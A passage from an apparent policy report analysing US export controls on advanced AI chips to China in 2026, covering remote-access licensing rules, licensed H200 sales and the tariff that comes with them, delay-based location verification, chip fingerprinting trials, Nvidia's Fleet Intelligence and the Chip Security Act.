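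It is less clear how to count several customers. BIS's preamble refers to access for "an entity", whereas Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight describe access for companies in the plural. If a data centre rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies, each has less than 12 million TPP, but together they have more than 14 million. Until BIS settles the point, a cautious operator will count the combined total.

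The licence test depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, not on its engineers' nationality or where they log in from. A German company's laboratory in Shanghai therefore passes, while Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore fails. BIS's explanation also covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Read literally, that might include a French developer that runs its chatbot in Norway and sells subscriptions to a bank in Shanghai. BIS probably didn't mean to require a licence for that, and developers have until 19 January 2027 to ask it to confirm this.

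A seller must obtain information about how the data centre vets its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. This is wider than the headquarters test. A Singapore start-up with a Chinese controlling shareholder may have no parent company, but the data centre still has to find out about the shareholder. Holland & Knight think BIS may be stretching "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. According to National Law Review, the seller must also keep records of the checks.

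Computing power doesn't count if customers use it only for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone. This exemption helps Chinese shopping and social media companies that serve foreign users. Holland & Knight quote a definition that covers only tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose. Anyone who relies on the exemption must file an online report.

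Checking that claim will be hard. The same H100 can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model overnight, and many data centres promise not to look at their customers' work. An operator could watch for changes in power use and network traffic, but training a recommender also keeps many chips busy for long periods. The word "exclusively" at least gives BIS a simple rule to enforce. A customer that needs the exemption could run its recommender on separate machines with their own network, which would make unrelated work on them easier to spot.

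Data centres that were already providing this much computing power before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. BIS takes 62 days on average to process an application, so an operator that files after about 17 December can't count on an answer in time. The stated penalty for missing the deadline is that the data centre may "face future export restrictions". That is mild wording for something BIS considers a violation, though losing access to future chips would worry most operators more than a fine.

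### Were some earlier arrangements already unlawful?

BIS says part of this was never allowed. The headquarters test in the October 2023 rule applies to chips "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS now claims those words have always covered both indirect purchases and data centres where such a company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the total computing power.

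A data centre in Japan illustrates the effect because an ordinary Japanese buyer needs no licence. The table assumes that the seller knew the facts when it shipped and that, except in the first row, the Chinese company had no part in the purchase.

| Arrangement | Usual reading before November 2026 | BIS's reading of the 2023 rule | Under section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's Tokyo subsidiary buys 400 H100s | Licence needed | Licence needed | Below the threshold |
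| A Japanese operator buys 400 H100s and rents them all to a Chinese company | No licence | Licence needed | Below the threshold |
| An operator with 10,000 H100s rents 2,000 to a Chinese company | No licence | No licence | Licence needed |
| An operator with 10,000 H100s rents 400 to a Chinese company | No licence | No licence | Below the threshold |

Both rules now apply, so the small Japanese operator in the second row still needs a licence if BIS is right about the 2023 wording. It would need one for 400 chips, while its large competitor could rent out the same number without one.

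On BIS's reading, the Jakarta arrangement probably needed a licence if INF Tech was to use all or most of Indosat's new racks and the racks counted as a data centre of their own. Whether the Malaysian rental needed one depends on how large the rest of the data centre was. The deposit is a problem for Megaspeed because, if Apex paid the full cost of the systems and had use of all of them, BIS could call Apex both an indirect buyer and the main user.

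BIS's best argument is based on the wording, because a chip can be "for" someone who never holds it, just as a company can buy a car for an employee and keep the title. The agency's case is strong for indirect purchases, because otherwise any Chinese company could have avoided the 2023 rule by having someone else sign the order.

The case against it is stronger for rentals. Earlier BIS guidance, quoted by WilmerHale, put renting computing power outside the EAR. The 2023 wording contains no 50% test, and few companies could have guessed that one applied. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act to gain this authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 added a separate red flag for renting out computing power to train certain models for Chinese companies, but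 BIS then said it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about the past "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them as a retroactive ban.

Politics may explain the change of position. In its announcement, BIS described the November rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

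A court would probably hear the question only after BIS penalised someone, since export law bars most ordinary challenges to the agency's rules. US courts sometimes accept an agency's reading of its own unclear regulation, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) that they should not do so when a new reading unfairly surprises people. A company that only rented out capacity in 2024 and had BIS's guidance on file would have a good defence, much better than that of a company that let a Chinese customer choose and pay for the machines.

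In the meantime, operators that report themselves, as BIS advises, can expect a smaller penalty but concede a point they might win. General Prohibition 10 could also prohibit repairing, selling or financing the chips.

### Is ownership easier to verify than a promise?

An ownership check is in some respects clearly better evidence than a signed end-user statement, which is about the future and mostly about intentions. Ownership is a present fact that people other than the buyer record. An exporter can order a company's registration documents, compare the shareholders with those in its accounts and ask its bank who controls it. Singapore requires companies to report the people who control them to a central register, though only officials can consult it. A false entry can be a crime under local law, so police may have a case that doesn't depend on the EAR.

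Each company in the ownership chain makes it harder to identify who controls the customer. Suppose a Chinese firm owns 60% of a Cayman Islands company, which owns 60% of a cloud company in Singapore. The Chinese firm's share of the profits is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, but it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels, so it controls the cloud company. An exporter who sees only the Singapore register finds a Cayman shareholder and can't tell who owns it.

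BIS tried a similar rule in September 2025. Its Affiliates Rule extended Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together held, directly or indirectly, a stake of 50% or more. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) explains that an exporter who could not determine the ownership had to resolve the question or apply for a licence. USCBC (2025), which represents American companies doing business with China, complained that its members had suspended transactions while trying to trace owners in places where "reliable data is unattainable". It estimated that the rule covered more than 20,000 Chinese entities. The council has an interest in lighter rules, but ownership is hard to trace through offshore companies.

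BIS soon suspended the Affiliates Rule and has extended the suspension beyond November 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*. BIS therefore had to name Megaspeed's parent and subsidiaries one by one. A subsidiary that Swiftdata registered next month would not be listed automatically, although an exporter who learned of the connection would have a strong red flag.

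Even a complete register can be misleading, because an owner can use a nominee, someone who holds the shares or sits on the board on another person's behalf. In the Malaysian case, for example, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese company had first rented servers through a Singapore subsidiary. As scrutiny of end users increased, the data centre asked it to use a Malaysian company instead, so it registered one with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. A data centre that suggests such an arrangement won't reveal it in the customer checks it sends to its supplier.

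The seller gets the results of those checks second-hand. It asks the data centre, the data centre asks its customer, and the customer may be renting out the capacity. At each step, someone signs a declaration that the party above them has little chance to verify. BIS can demand the records later, but it has few officers abroad to check them.

American registration doesn't reveal who owns a company either. Since March 2025 the US Treasury has not required American companies to report their real owners. Officials can therefore find it harder to identify the owners of a Delaware company than those of a Singaporean one. Yet the November rule exempts American-headquartered buyers from the new licence requirement for five countries.

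Ownership also doesn't show who the customer is in an ordinary rental. A data centre can belong entirely to local investors and have only one customer, in Shanghai. A buyer's funding is therefore often more revealing than its ownership. When a new company orders billions of dollars of hardware, the supplier can ask to see its loan agreements and records of customer deposits before accepting the order, as banks routinely do when they lend on that scale. A supplier that had asked Megaspeed who was funding the 615 systems, and had insisted on seeing the contract, would have learned about Apex's deposit long before Reuters did.

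## H200 sales to China: testing and certification as conditions of a licence

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same computing circuits as the H100 but more and faster memory. In January 2026 it was roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary appears in Megaspeed's contracts, became one of the approved buyers and could order the chip in its own name. For such a sale, the exporter names its Chinese customer and certifies facts about the chip, the American market and the buyer. BIS decides whether those facts justify a licence.

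BIS wrote the policy into the EAR on 15 January 2026 and expected about 100 more licence applications a year. An application without the certifications still faces the old presumption of denial.

### What the exporter certifies

A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads and writes its memory. It often limits how fast a finished model can answer, because the chip has to keep rereading the model's weights as it produces text. The makers' data sheets give these figures:

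| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS evidently set the TPP limit to fit AMD's chip, which passes by less than 1%.

Exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The preamble to the rule states this cap in units and the regulation states it in total TPP, but the two are equivalent for a single model. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers since launch, it could export 500,000. The cap also rules out chips designed only for China, such as the versions with slower links that Nvidia made after 2022, because none are shipped to American customers.

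The exporter must also certify that the exports won't delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips, and won't take foundry capacity away from such orders. This is hard to promise because TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so a production slot used for one could probably have gone to the other. If American customers are waiting longer than usual for Blackwell, Nvidia can safely certify only H200s it already has in stock. BIS can check the certification against Nvidia's order book.

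Checking the buyer is harder. The exporter confirms that the chips aren't for military, intelligence or weapons use, and describes to BIS the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, BIS also gets a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. For a cloud company like Alibaba, that could mean listing every Chinese customer due to use the chips, and the list would need updating whenever another signed up.

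A buyer that rents out computing power also needs BIS's agreement to share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone the licence doesn't name. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. A literal reading of the condition would bar it from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s. But the weights don't show which chips were used to train the model, so BIS would need Alibaba's own records to prove a breach.

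The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets the exporter verify the conditions on rented computing power "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", which in practice means asking the buyer. BIS may confirm any certification by whatever method it chooses, but its inspectors depend on the Chinese government's cooperation when they work in China.

### What a laboratory can prove

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, must not be controlled by a company from Macau or a D:5 country, and may earn nothing from the export except its fee. It checks the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, speed of links to other chips and amount of memory in the package. It can choose a sample from each batch to test.

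Sampling makes sense here because a batch of H200s comes off one production line, and Nvidia has little reason to include a different chip. In a warehouse of suspected dummies, by contrast, any box could hold something different.

TPP is a theoretical maximum, and real work always runs slower, so a timed calculation can show only that a chip reaches at least a certain speed. To establish the maximum, the laboratory also needs to know how many arithmetic circuits are active, how fast they can run, and whether the buyer could raise either number with new software. The rule doesn't prescribe a method. This hardly matters for the H200, whose TPP is about a quarter below the rule's limit, but it would matter for a stronger chip whose performance the maker had reduced to get under the limit.

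In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the testing as a check on "performance and security". The regulation lists no security test, so the laboratory's certificate doesn't rule out hidden functions.

The laboratory also can't find out who will use the chip after delivery. An H200 that passes testing in California has the same specification whether it goes to Tencent's data centre or a military institute, and the certificate stays accurate if the buyer resells the chip. The laboratory could help later investigators by recording the electronic serial number of every chip in the shipment, but the rule doesn't require this.

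### The tariff and the detour through the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and the laboratory must test the chips there. Chips bound for China therefore cross the Pacific twice, and the importer pays a 25% tariff when they arrive in the United States.

Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January 2026 under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security. It applies to a narrow group of chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Chips for American data centres are exempt, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Additional tariff imposed on imports of some semiconductors*. The duty therefore applies to an H200 that enters the United States on its way to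 China, but not to one bound for a data centre in Ohio.

Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but EY (2026) reports that the proclamation does not allow this. Importers also sometimes avoid duty by keeping goods in a foreign-trade zone, a secured site that customs law treats as outside the country for duty purposes. Perhaps by accident, BIS's rule makes that difficult because it requires the laboratory to test the chips in the "customs territory of the United States", which seems to exclude these zones.

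Collecting the money through a tariff avoids two legal obstacles. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application. A court might still treat a tariff aimed at goods bound for China as an export tax. Nvidia is the obvious company to bring that case, but it had lobbied for months for permission to make these sales.

The tariff may also raise less than a quarter of the sale price, because customs officers apply the rate to the value declared on import. If Nvidia declared $20,000 for a chip and the Chinese buyer paid $25,000, the government would receive $5,000, or 20% of the sale.

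Routing the chips through the United States helps enforcement more than it raises revenue. For a licensed H200, US officials have an import entry, a laboratory certificate and an export declaration, and they can compare all three with the licence. They may have no record of a server that travels from Malaysia to Thailand. The H200 is also physically in the United States, so US jurisdiction over it doesn't depend on the foreign direct product rule.

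Chinese officials reportedly worry that H200s could acquire hidden vulnerabilities as they pass through American territory, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. A certificate from an American laboratory is unlikely to reassure them if the laboratory doesn't look for such vulnerabilities.

### Licences, deliveries and the Hong Kong stockpile

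By late February 2026 Nvidia had a licence for a small number of chips. Colette Kress, its finance chief, said on 25 February that the company had earned nothing from the approved sales and didn't know whether China would admit the chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May the Commerce Department had reportedly cleared ten Chinese firms, each for up to 75,000 chips, but the firms held back after guidance from the Chinese government, Engadget reports. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

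Beijing had in effect set up its own licensing system. In January Chinese officials told some companies they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. By July they had told companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training models, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to run their finished models mainly on Chinese processors. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August under import licences that China grants case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

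On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100 and H200, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that Nvidia didn't say how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200.

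The halt was Nvidia's decision, or perhaps a response to Beijing. US licensing policy appears unchanged, as BIS announced no change to it in the summary of its 19 November 2026 rule.

Earlier that month, two unnamed sources had said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for about 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Some of the chips may have left Nvidia before it counted them as sold, some may have come through other channels, or the sources may be wrong. If all 600,000 were licensed exports, the 50% cap would mean that Nvidia had shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers.

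Storing the chips in Hong Kong can satisfy both the US and Chinese governments. James reports that most of each company's American allowance, understood to be as many as 100,000 chips, has to stay outside the mainland. But BIS still presumes denial if a Chinese company wants the chips for a site in another country. Morrison Foerster notes that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. Licensed chips in Hong Kong have therefore already completed their export under US law, and need only Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

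### Do lawful sales replace smuggling?

Unofficial H200 prices in China have risen so far. They should fall as licensed chips arrive if, as supporters of the sales argue, a company with a lawful supplier has no reason to pay a smuggler. According to one of CNA's sources, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than $100,000 a chip, even allowing for the rest of the server. A licensed chip at the assumed $25,000 would cost about $31,000 with the full tariff.

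The supporters could still be right, because Beijing held back most of the lawful supply while demand was growing. A large, steady supply of licensed H200s would probably lower the unofficial price, since few companies would pay a smuggler three times the lawful price for a chip without a warranty.

Even then, smugglers would keep some customers. The licence conditions exclude the armed forces and organisations on the Entity List, so those buyers would still need a smuggler, as would anyone who wanted a newer chip. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan, about $3 million, for a Blackwell server, and the 130 servers in the Keelung case contained B300s. Licensed sales could therefore reduce the smuggling of older chips without affecting the trade in newer ones, which is the most profitable part.

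They could also feed it, because Engadget reports that approved companies may buy through intermediaries, which could again involve the resellers who caused trouble in the earlier cases. CNA's sources said small quantities of chips had already been shipped through intermediaries and indirect routes. They didn't say whether any came from the Hong Kong stockpile, but at these prices its owners have a strong reason to sell.

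### Dependence and computing power

Jensen Huang, who lobbied for the sales as Nvidia's chief executive before he resigned in November 2026, made a different argument for them, that AI systems around the world should run on American technology. Kessler likewise said that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Chinese companies' orders support this argument. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price.

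The Chinese government is trying to avoid long-term dependence on American chips. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said in January that China was "rejecting" the H200. Under Beijing's July guidance, companies would use American chips for training, where Chinese ones are weaker, and give Chinese chipmakers the growing business of running finished models. China thus gets much of the benefit of the H200 without relying on it in the long term. Refusing to sell the chip wouldn't necessarily preserve American influence either, since Beijing was supporting its own chipmakers while the ban was in force.

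Democrats in Congress call the policy a huge mistake that will help China's military and economy. The military benefit is hard to measure from public evidence, but the computing power is substantial. The 10,000 H200s that one company obtained have a combined TPP of about 158 million, 13 times the November 2026 threshold for data centres that serve Chinese customers. They could repeat DeepSeek's reported training run for V3 in about 12 days. Licensed sales in one quarter came to $2.4 billion, nearly five times the value of the servers that prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants diverted in a few weeks of 2025.

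With a licence, American officials at least know the buyer and the quantity, and they can refuse the next application. But the policy is most lenient in the places that are hardest for them to inspect. BIS will consider an application from ByteDance to buy 10,000 H200s for a data centre in Beijing on its merits, but it will presume denial if the same chips are for ByteDance's own site in Malaysia, which American officers could visit much more easily.

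## Location checks built into chips and servers

An end-use check shows where a server was on one day, and the inspector may be reading the serial number from a sticker that somebody has moved. Several researchers and members of Congress want chips to prove their identity electronically instead, often enough for officials to notice within weeks if a server has left its declared country. The leading method, delay-based location verification, measures how long a chip takes to answer a message and uses that time to calculate the farthest away it could be. GPS would be more precise, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

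### A signed reply against the clock

The H100 already has the main component needed for a location check, a built-in secret key, which could also expose a dummy server. The chip signs data with this key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The location check has five steps.

1. The owner registers the chip and the place where it will run.
2. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
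3. The chip signs the number and sends the signature back.
4. The landmark server stops the clock and checks the signature with the chip's public key.
5. It converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

An inspector in a warehouse can unplug a server to stop it from forwarding the number to a chip elsewhere. A landmark server can't prevent forwarding, but forwarding increases the response time that the landmark server measures.

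Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. The signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × speed of the signal.

A round trip of 5 milliseconds puts the chip within ½ × 5 × 300 = 750 km. If the whole route were ordinary fibre, the limit would be 500 km. Officials should use the larger figure, because radio links and some newer cables carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum.

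Suppose a company declares that its server is in Singapore, and the landmark server is there too. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a signal from Singapore to Hong Kong and back needs at least 17.3 milliseconds in a vacuum and 26 in fibre.

| Round trip from the Singapore landmark | Greatest distance at vacuum speed | Greatest distance in fibre | Could the chip be in Hong Kong? |
|---|---|---|---|
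| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km | No |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km | No |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only over a link much faster than ordinary fibre |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Yes |

A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply doesn't establish where it is. A 30-millisecond reply could come from a server in Hong Kong, or from one across the street from the landmark whose internet provider routed the traffic through another city or whose owner deliberately added a delay. Because congestion can only slow a signal, officials can send a hundred challenges and keep only the fastest reply. A rule based on this method would have to make the owner responsible for producing at least one fast reply.

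The check is too coarse to show that a server has moved to another building or across the strait to Malaysia, because a circle of 750 km around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and all the data centres in Johor. It works well in Singapore for ruling out China, since Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is nearly 2,000 km away. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the reply came back within about 0.9 milliseconds. Adding landmarks narrows the area because the chip has to be inside every circle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests extra checks for users near a restricted country's border.

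The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature. If signing took 10 milliseconds, a chip in the same building as the landmark could appear to be up to 1,500 km away. Officials can subtract the normal signing time, but a chip that signs faster than they assume could then be farther away than they calculate.

### Trials of location and identity checks

Avellar and Grunewald report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that developers have built a rudimentary version of the method for the H100. According to Transformer, the demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, so a network of landmarks may not need its own hardware.

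Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, give more detailed accuracy figures for a different design that doesn't use the manufacturer's key. They rented several Nvidia chips and identified them by tiny differences in how long each part of a chip takes to read its memory. To locate a server with a B200, they timed signals from 169 RIPE Atlas probes, small measuring devices that volunteers connect to the internet. One probe reported a physically impossible time, probably because its registered position was wrong, so they discarded it. Using the other 168, they placed the server within 44 km of the data centre the rental company had named. The shortest round trip took 0.79 milliseconds, which at fibre speed means the server was at most 79 km from that probe.

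Alpay and Alpay then tested 11 false locations against the same timings and ruled out all of them. For an older chip, the V100, the estimate was within 270 km of the declared site, and the timings again ruled out all 11 false locations. In an earlier, much less successful run, only 30 of 48 landmarks gave a usable time, and the tightest limit was 3,168 km. That run ruled out nine of 11 false locations but left Reykjavik possible for a machine declared in Sofia, about 3,700 km away. The later runs did better mainly because they had landmarks near the machine.

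These error rates are encouraging, but they come from a handful of machines, and nobody was trying to cheat. Alpay and Alpay picked the false locations on a map and did not move any chips. The rental company supplied the true location, which they could not check, so 44 km is the distance from a claimed location. The probes also timed the server's network port, while the chip's fingerprint came from a separate measurement. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint stops another machine from answering for a distant chip, but a stronger test would time the fingerprint reply itself.

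Someone with the chip in a well-equipped laboratory might also extract its secret key and leave a decoy in Singapore to sign replies. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes using a physical fingerprint instead of the key. The test makes many parts of the chip race to update a shared counter. Manufacturing differences affect the order in which the parts reach the counter, and that order identifies the chip. Each challenge sets up a different race, so a recording of an earlier answer is useless.

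Tee and Happel tested fingerprinting on 24 H200s, running each of two challenges ten times per chip, for a total of 480 runs. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound is 98.5%. Even if the single-run accuracy held for a fleet of 100,000 chips, the test would misidentify about 1,200 in every round. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they still need to test more chips and find out whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes.

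Timing is a bigger obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so running the test 1% faster than expected would save 29 milliseconds, which is longer than a signal takes to travel through fibre from Singapore to Hong Kong and back. The fingerprint can help to show which chip is answering, but it isn't yet fast enough to show where that chip is. For now the stored key is the better choice against ordinary smugglers, because every chip has its own key and a reseller with 2,000 chips would have to pay for the laboratory work 2,000 times.

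### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In May 2025 Nvidia said publicly that it couldn't track its products after selling them, according to TechRider.ro's *Un congresman american vrea să introducă o lege*, which relays a Reuters report. Seven months later it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but didn't say whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). By 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang had told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia developed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper.

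The location feature uses the method described above, combining the chip's built-in identity with the communication delay to servers that Nvidia runs. Avellar and Grunewald expected it to appear first on Blackwell chips. The older chips in most of the prosecutions may therefore lack the feature unless Nvidia extends it to them, which the H100 prototype suggests is possible.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software will verify which chips these companies have, and where, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, out of the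 millions that Nvidia sells each year.

This requirement would work well for a company like Megaspeed, which ran data centres and expected to keep buying chips, though it wouldn't reveal a Chinese customer using them remotely. It would be less effective against a front company that buys servers, never installs the software and disappears. Hao Global was not a cloud provider, and its chips would never have reported their location.

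That silence can still be useful. Suppose Nvidia expects a shipment to Thailand to come online within 60 days. If 2,000 of the chips haven't reported by day 61, it can ask the buyer why and hold the next order until it gets an answer. In the Earthmade case, by comparison, the charges came about two years after the alleged shipments. Silence can have innocent causes, such as a building that is waiting for electricity or a bank that keeps its machines off the internet. A missed deadline is therefore a reason to send an inspector, not proof of diversion. Checks also have to continue after the first reply, because a smuggler could switch a server on in Bangkok and ship it to Shenzhen the next week.

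Avellar and Grunewald warn that anyone who gains control of a landmark server could falsify the timings. Nvidia owns the landmarks in Fleet Intelligence and earns money from the customers it is checking. The Commerce Department could reduce that conflict of interest by running a few landmarks of its own and comparing the results.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering whether to require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a matching bill in the House. The act covers AI chips and computers classified under 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The Commerce Department would have to require these products to have a "chip security mechanism", which verifies location, before anyone exports, re-exports or transfers them abroad. Sellers would also have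 to report diversion.

The original bill gave 180 days for this, and an amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August allowed a year. The amendment would have required companies that had received "a license, or other authorization" for the goods to report diversion. Read literally, this leaves out a seller whose shipment needed no licence, such as one sending servers to Taiwan, where the alleged Keelung scheme began.

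Both the August amendment and the later House bill call for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". This wording seems to fix the standard on the day the president signs the bill. If delay checks were not ready for a particular chip on that day, its maker could argue for something weaker. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the drafted act would accept site inspections, company statements or signals from the chip. A company statement is another form of certificate, so if the Commerce Department accepted it as sufficient, the act would add little to the end-user statements that Hsu and others are said to have falsified or have admitted falsifying.

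The act also provides only for locating chips. Infobae points out that it wouldn't let anyone switch off a smuggled server. Foster plans a tougher bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report on Senator Jim Banks's website, predicted that the Senate's text would include it, and by November it did. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House had not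 endorsed the bill. In early December it was still a proposal, and lawmakers were waiting to hear from Huang before deciding how hard to push for it, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

One BIS authorisation for foreign data centres required operators to be able to verify that chips hadn't left the country, and named delay-based checks as one way to do so (rebuilding.tech, *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*). BIS could probably attach the same condition to individual licences without waiting for Congress, but the condition wouldn't cover sales that need no licence.

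### Trackers, registries and random samples

A delay check doesn't work while a chip is in a box. Avellar and Grunewald consider this its main limitation, and much of the smuggling in the prosecuted cases allegedly happened before anyone in the declared country had switched the servers on. Simpler tools can cover that period.

**Trackers in shipments.** A battery-powered tracker finds its position by satellite or from nearby phone masts and reports it over the mobile network. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought were likely to go to China. At an assumed $100 each, trackers for all 130 servers in the Keelung order would have cost $13,000, or about 0.03% of the servers' reported value. But a tracker only shows where the packaging or case is, and anyone who finds it can leave it behind in the warehouse.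 Trackers are therefore most useful when officials already have a suspect who doesn't know about them. If a law required trackers in every box, smugglers would know to look for them.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central registry of chip serial numbers and their owners, who would have to report each sale. Owners could file false reports, but officials could detect some of them by comparing entries. For example, if a Singapore reseller reports selling 400 chips to a Malaysian company and the company registers only 250, officials would know to question both. The registry would also provide declared locations for inspectors and landmark servers to check. Malaysia's trade minister has asked for a list of chip importers, which a shared registry would provide. Coverage is likely to be poor after the second or third resale, because the registry needs the cooperation of foreign resellers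 and their governments.

**Random samples.** With a registry, officials can choose chips at random and check only those. If a company has diverted 5% of a large fleet and inspectors check 60 chips, the chance that they find at least one missing is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁶⁰ = 1 − 0.046 ≈ 95%.

If 5% of a fleet's chips were missing, 60 random checks would find three of the missing chips on average. The chance of detecting a diversion is nearly the same for a fleet of 10,000 chips as for one of 100,000. Smaller diversions are harder to catch: if only 1% of the chips are missing, 60 checks have a 45% chance of finding at least one.

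A missing chip may have been replaced rather than stolen. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% a year needed replacing. If a registry is a year out of date and the operator has recorded no repairs, a sample of 60 chips has a 24% chance of including at least one that has been replaced, even if none has been stolen. Inspectors therefore need the repair records before they accuse anyone.

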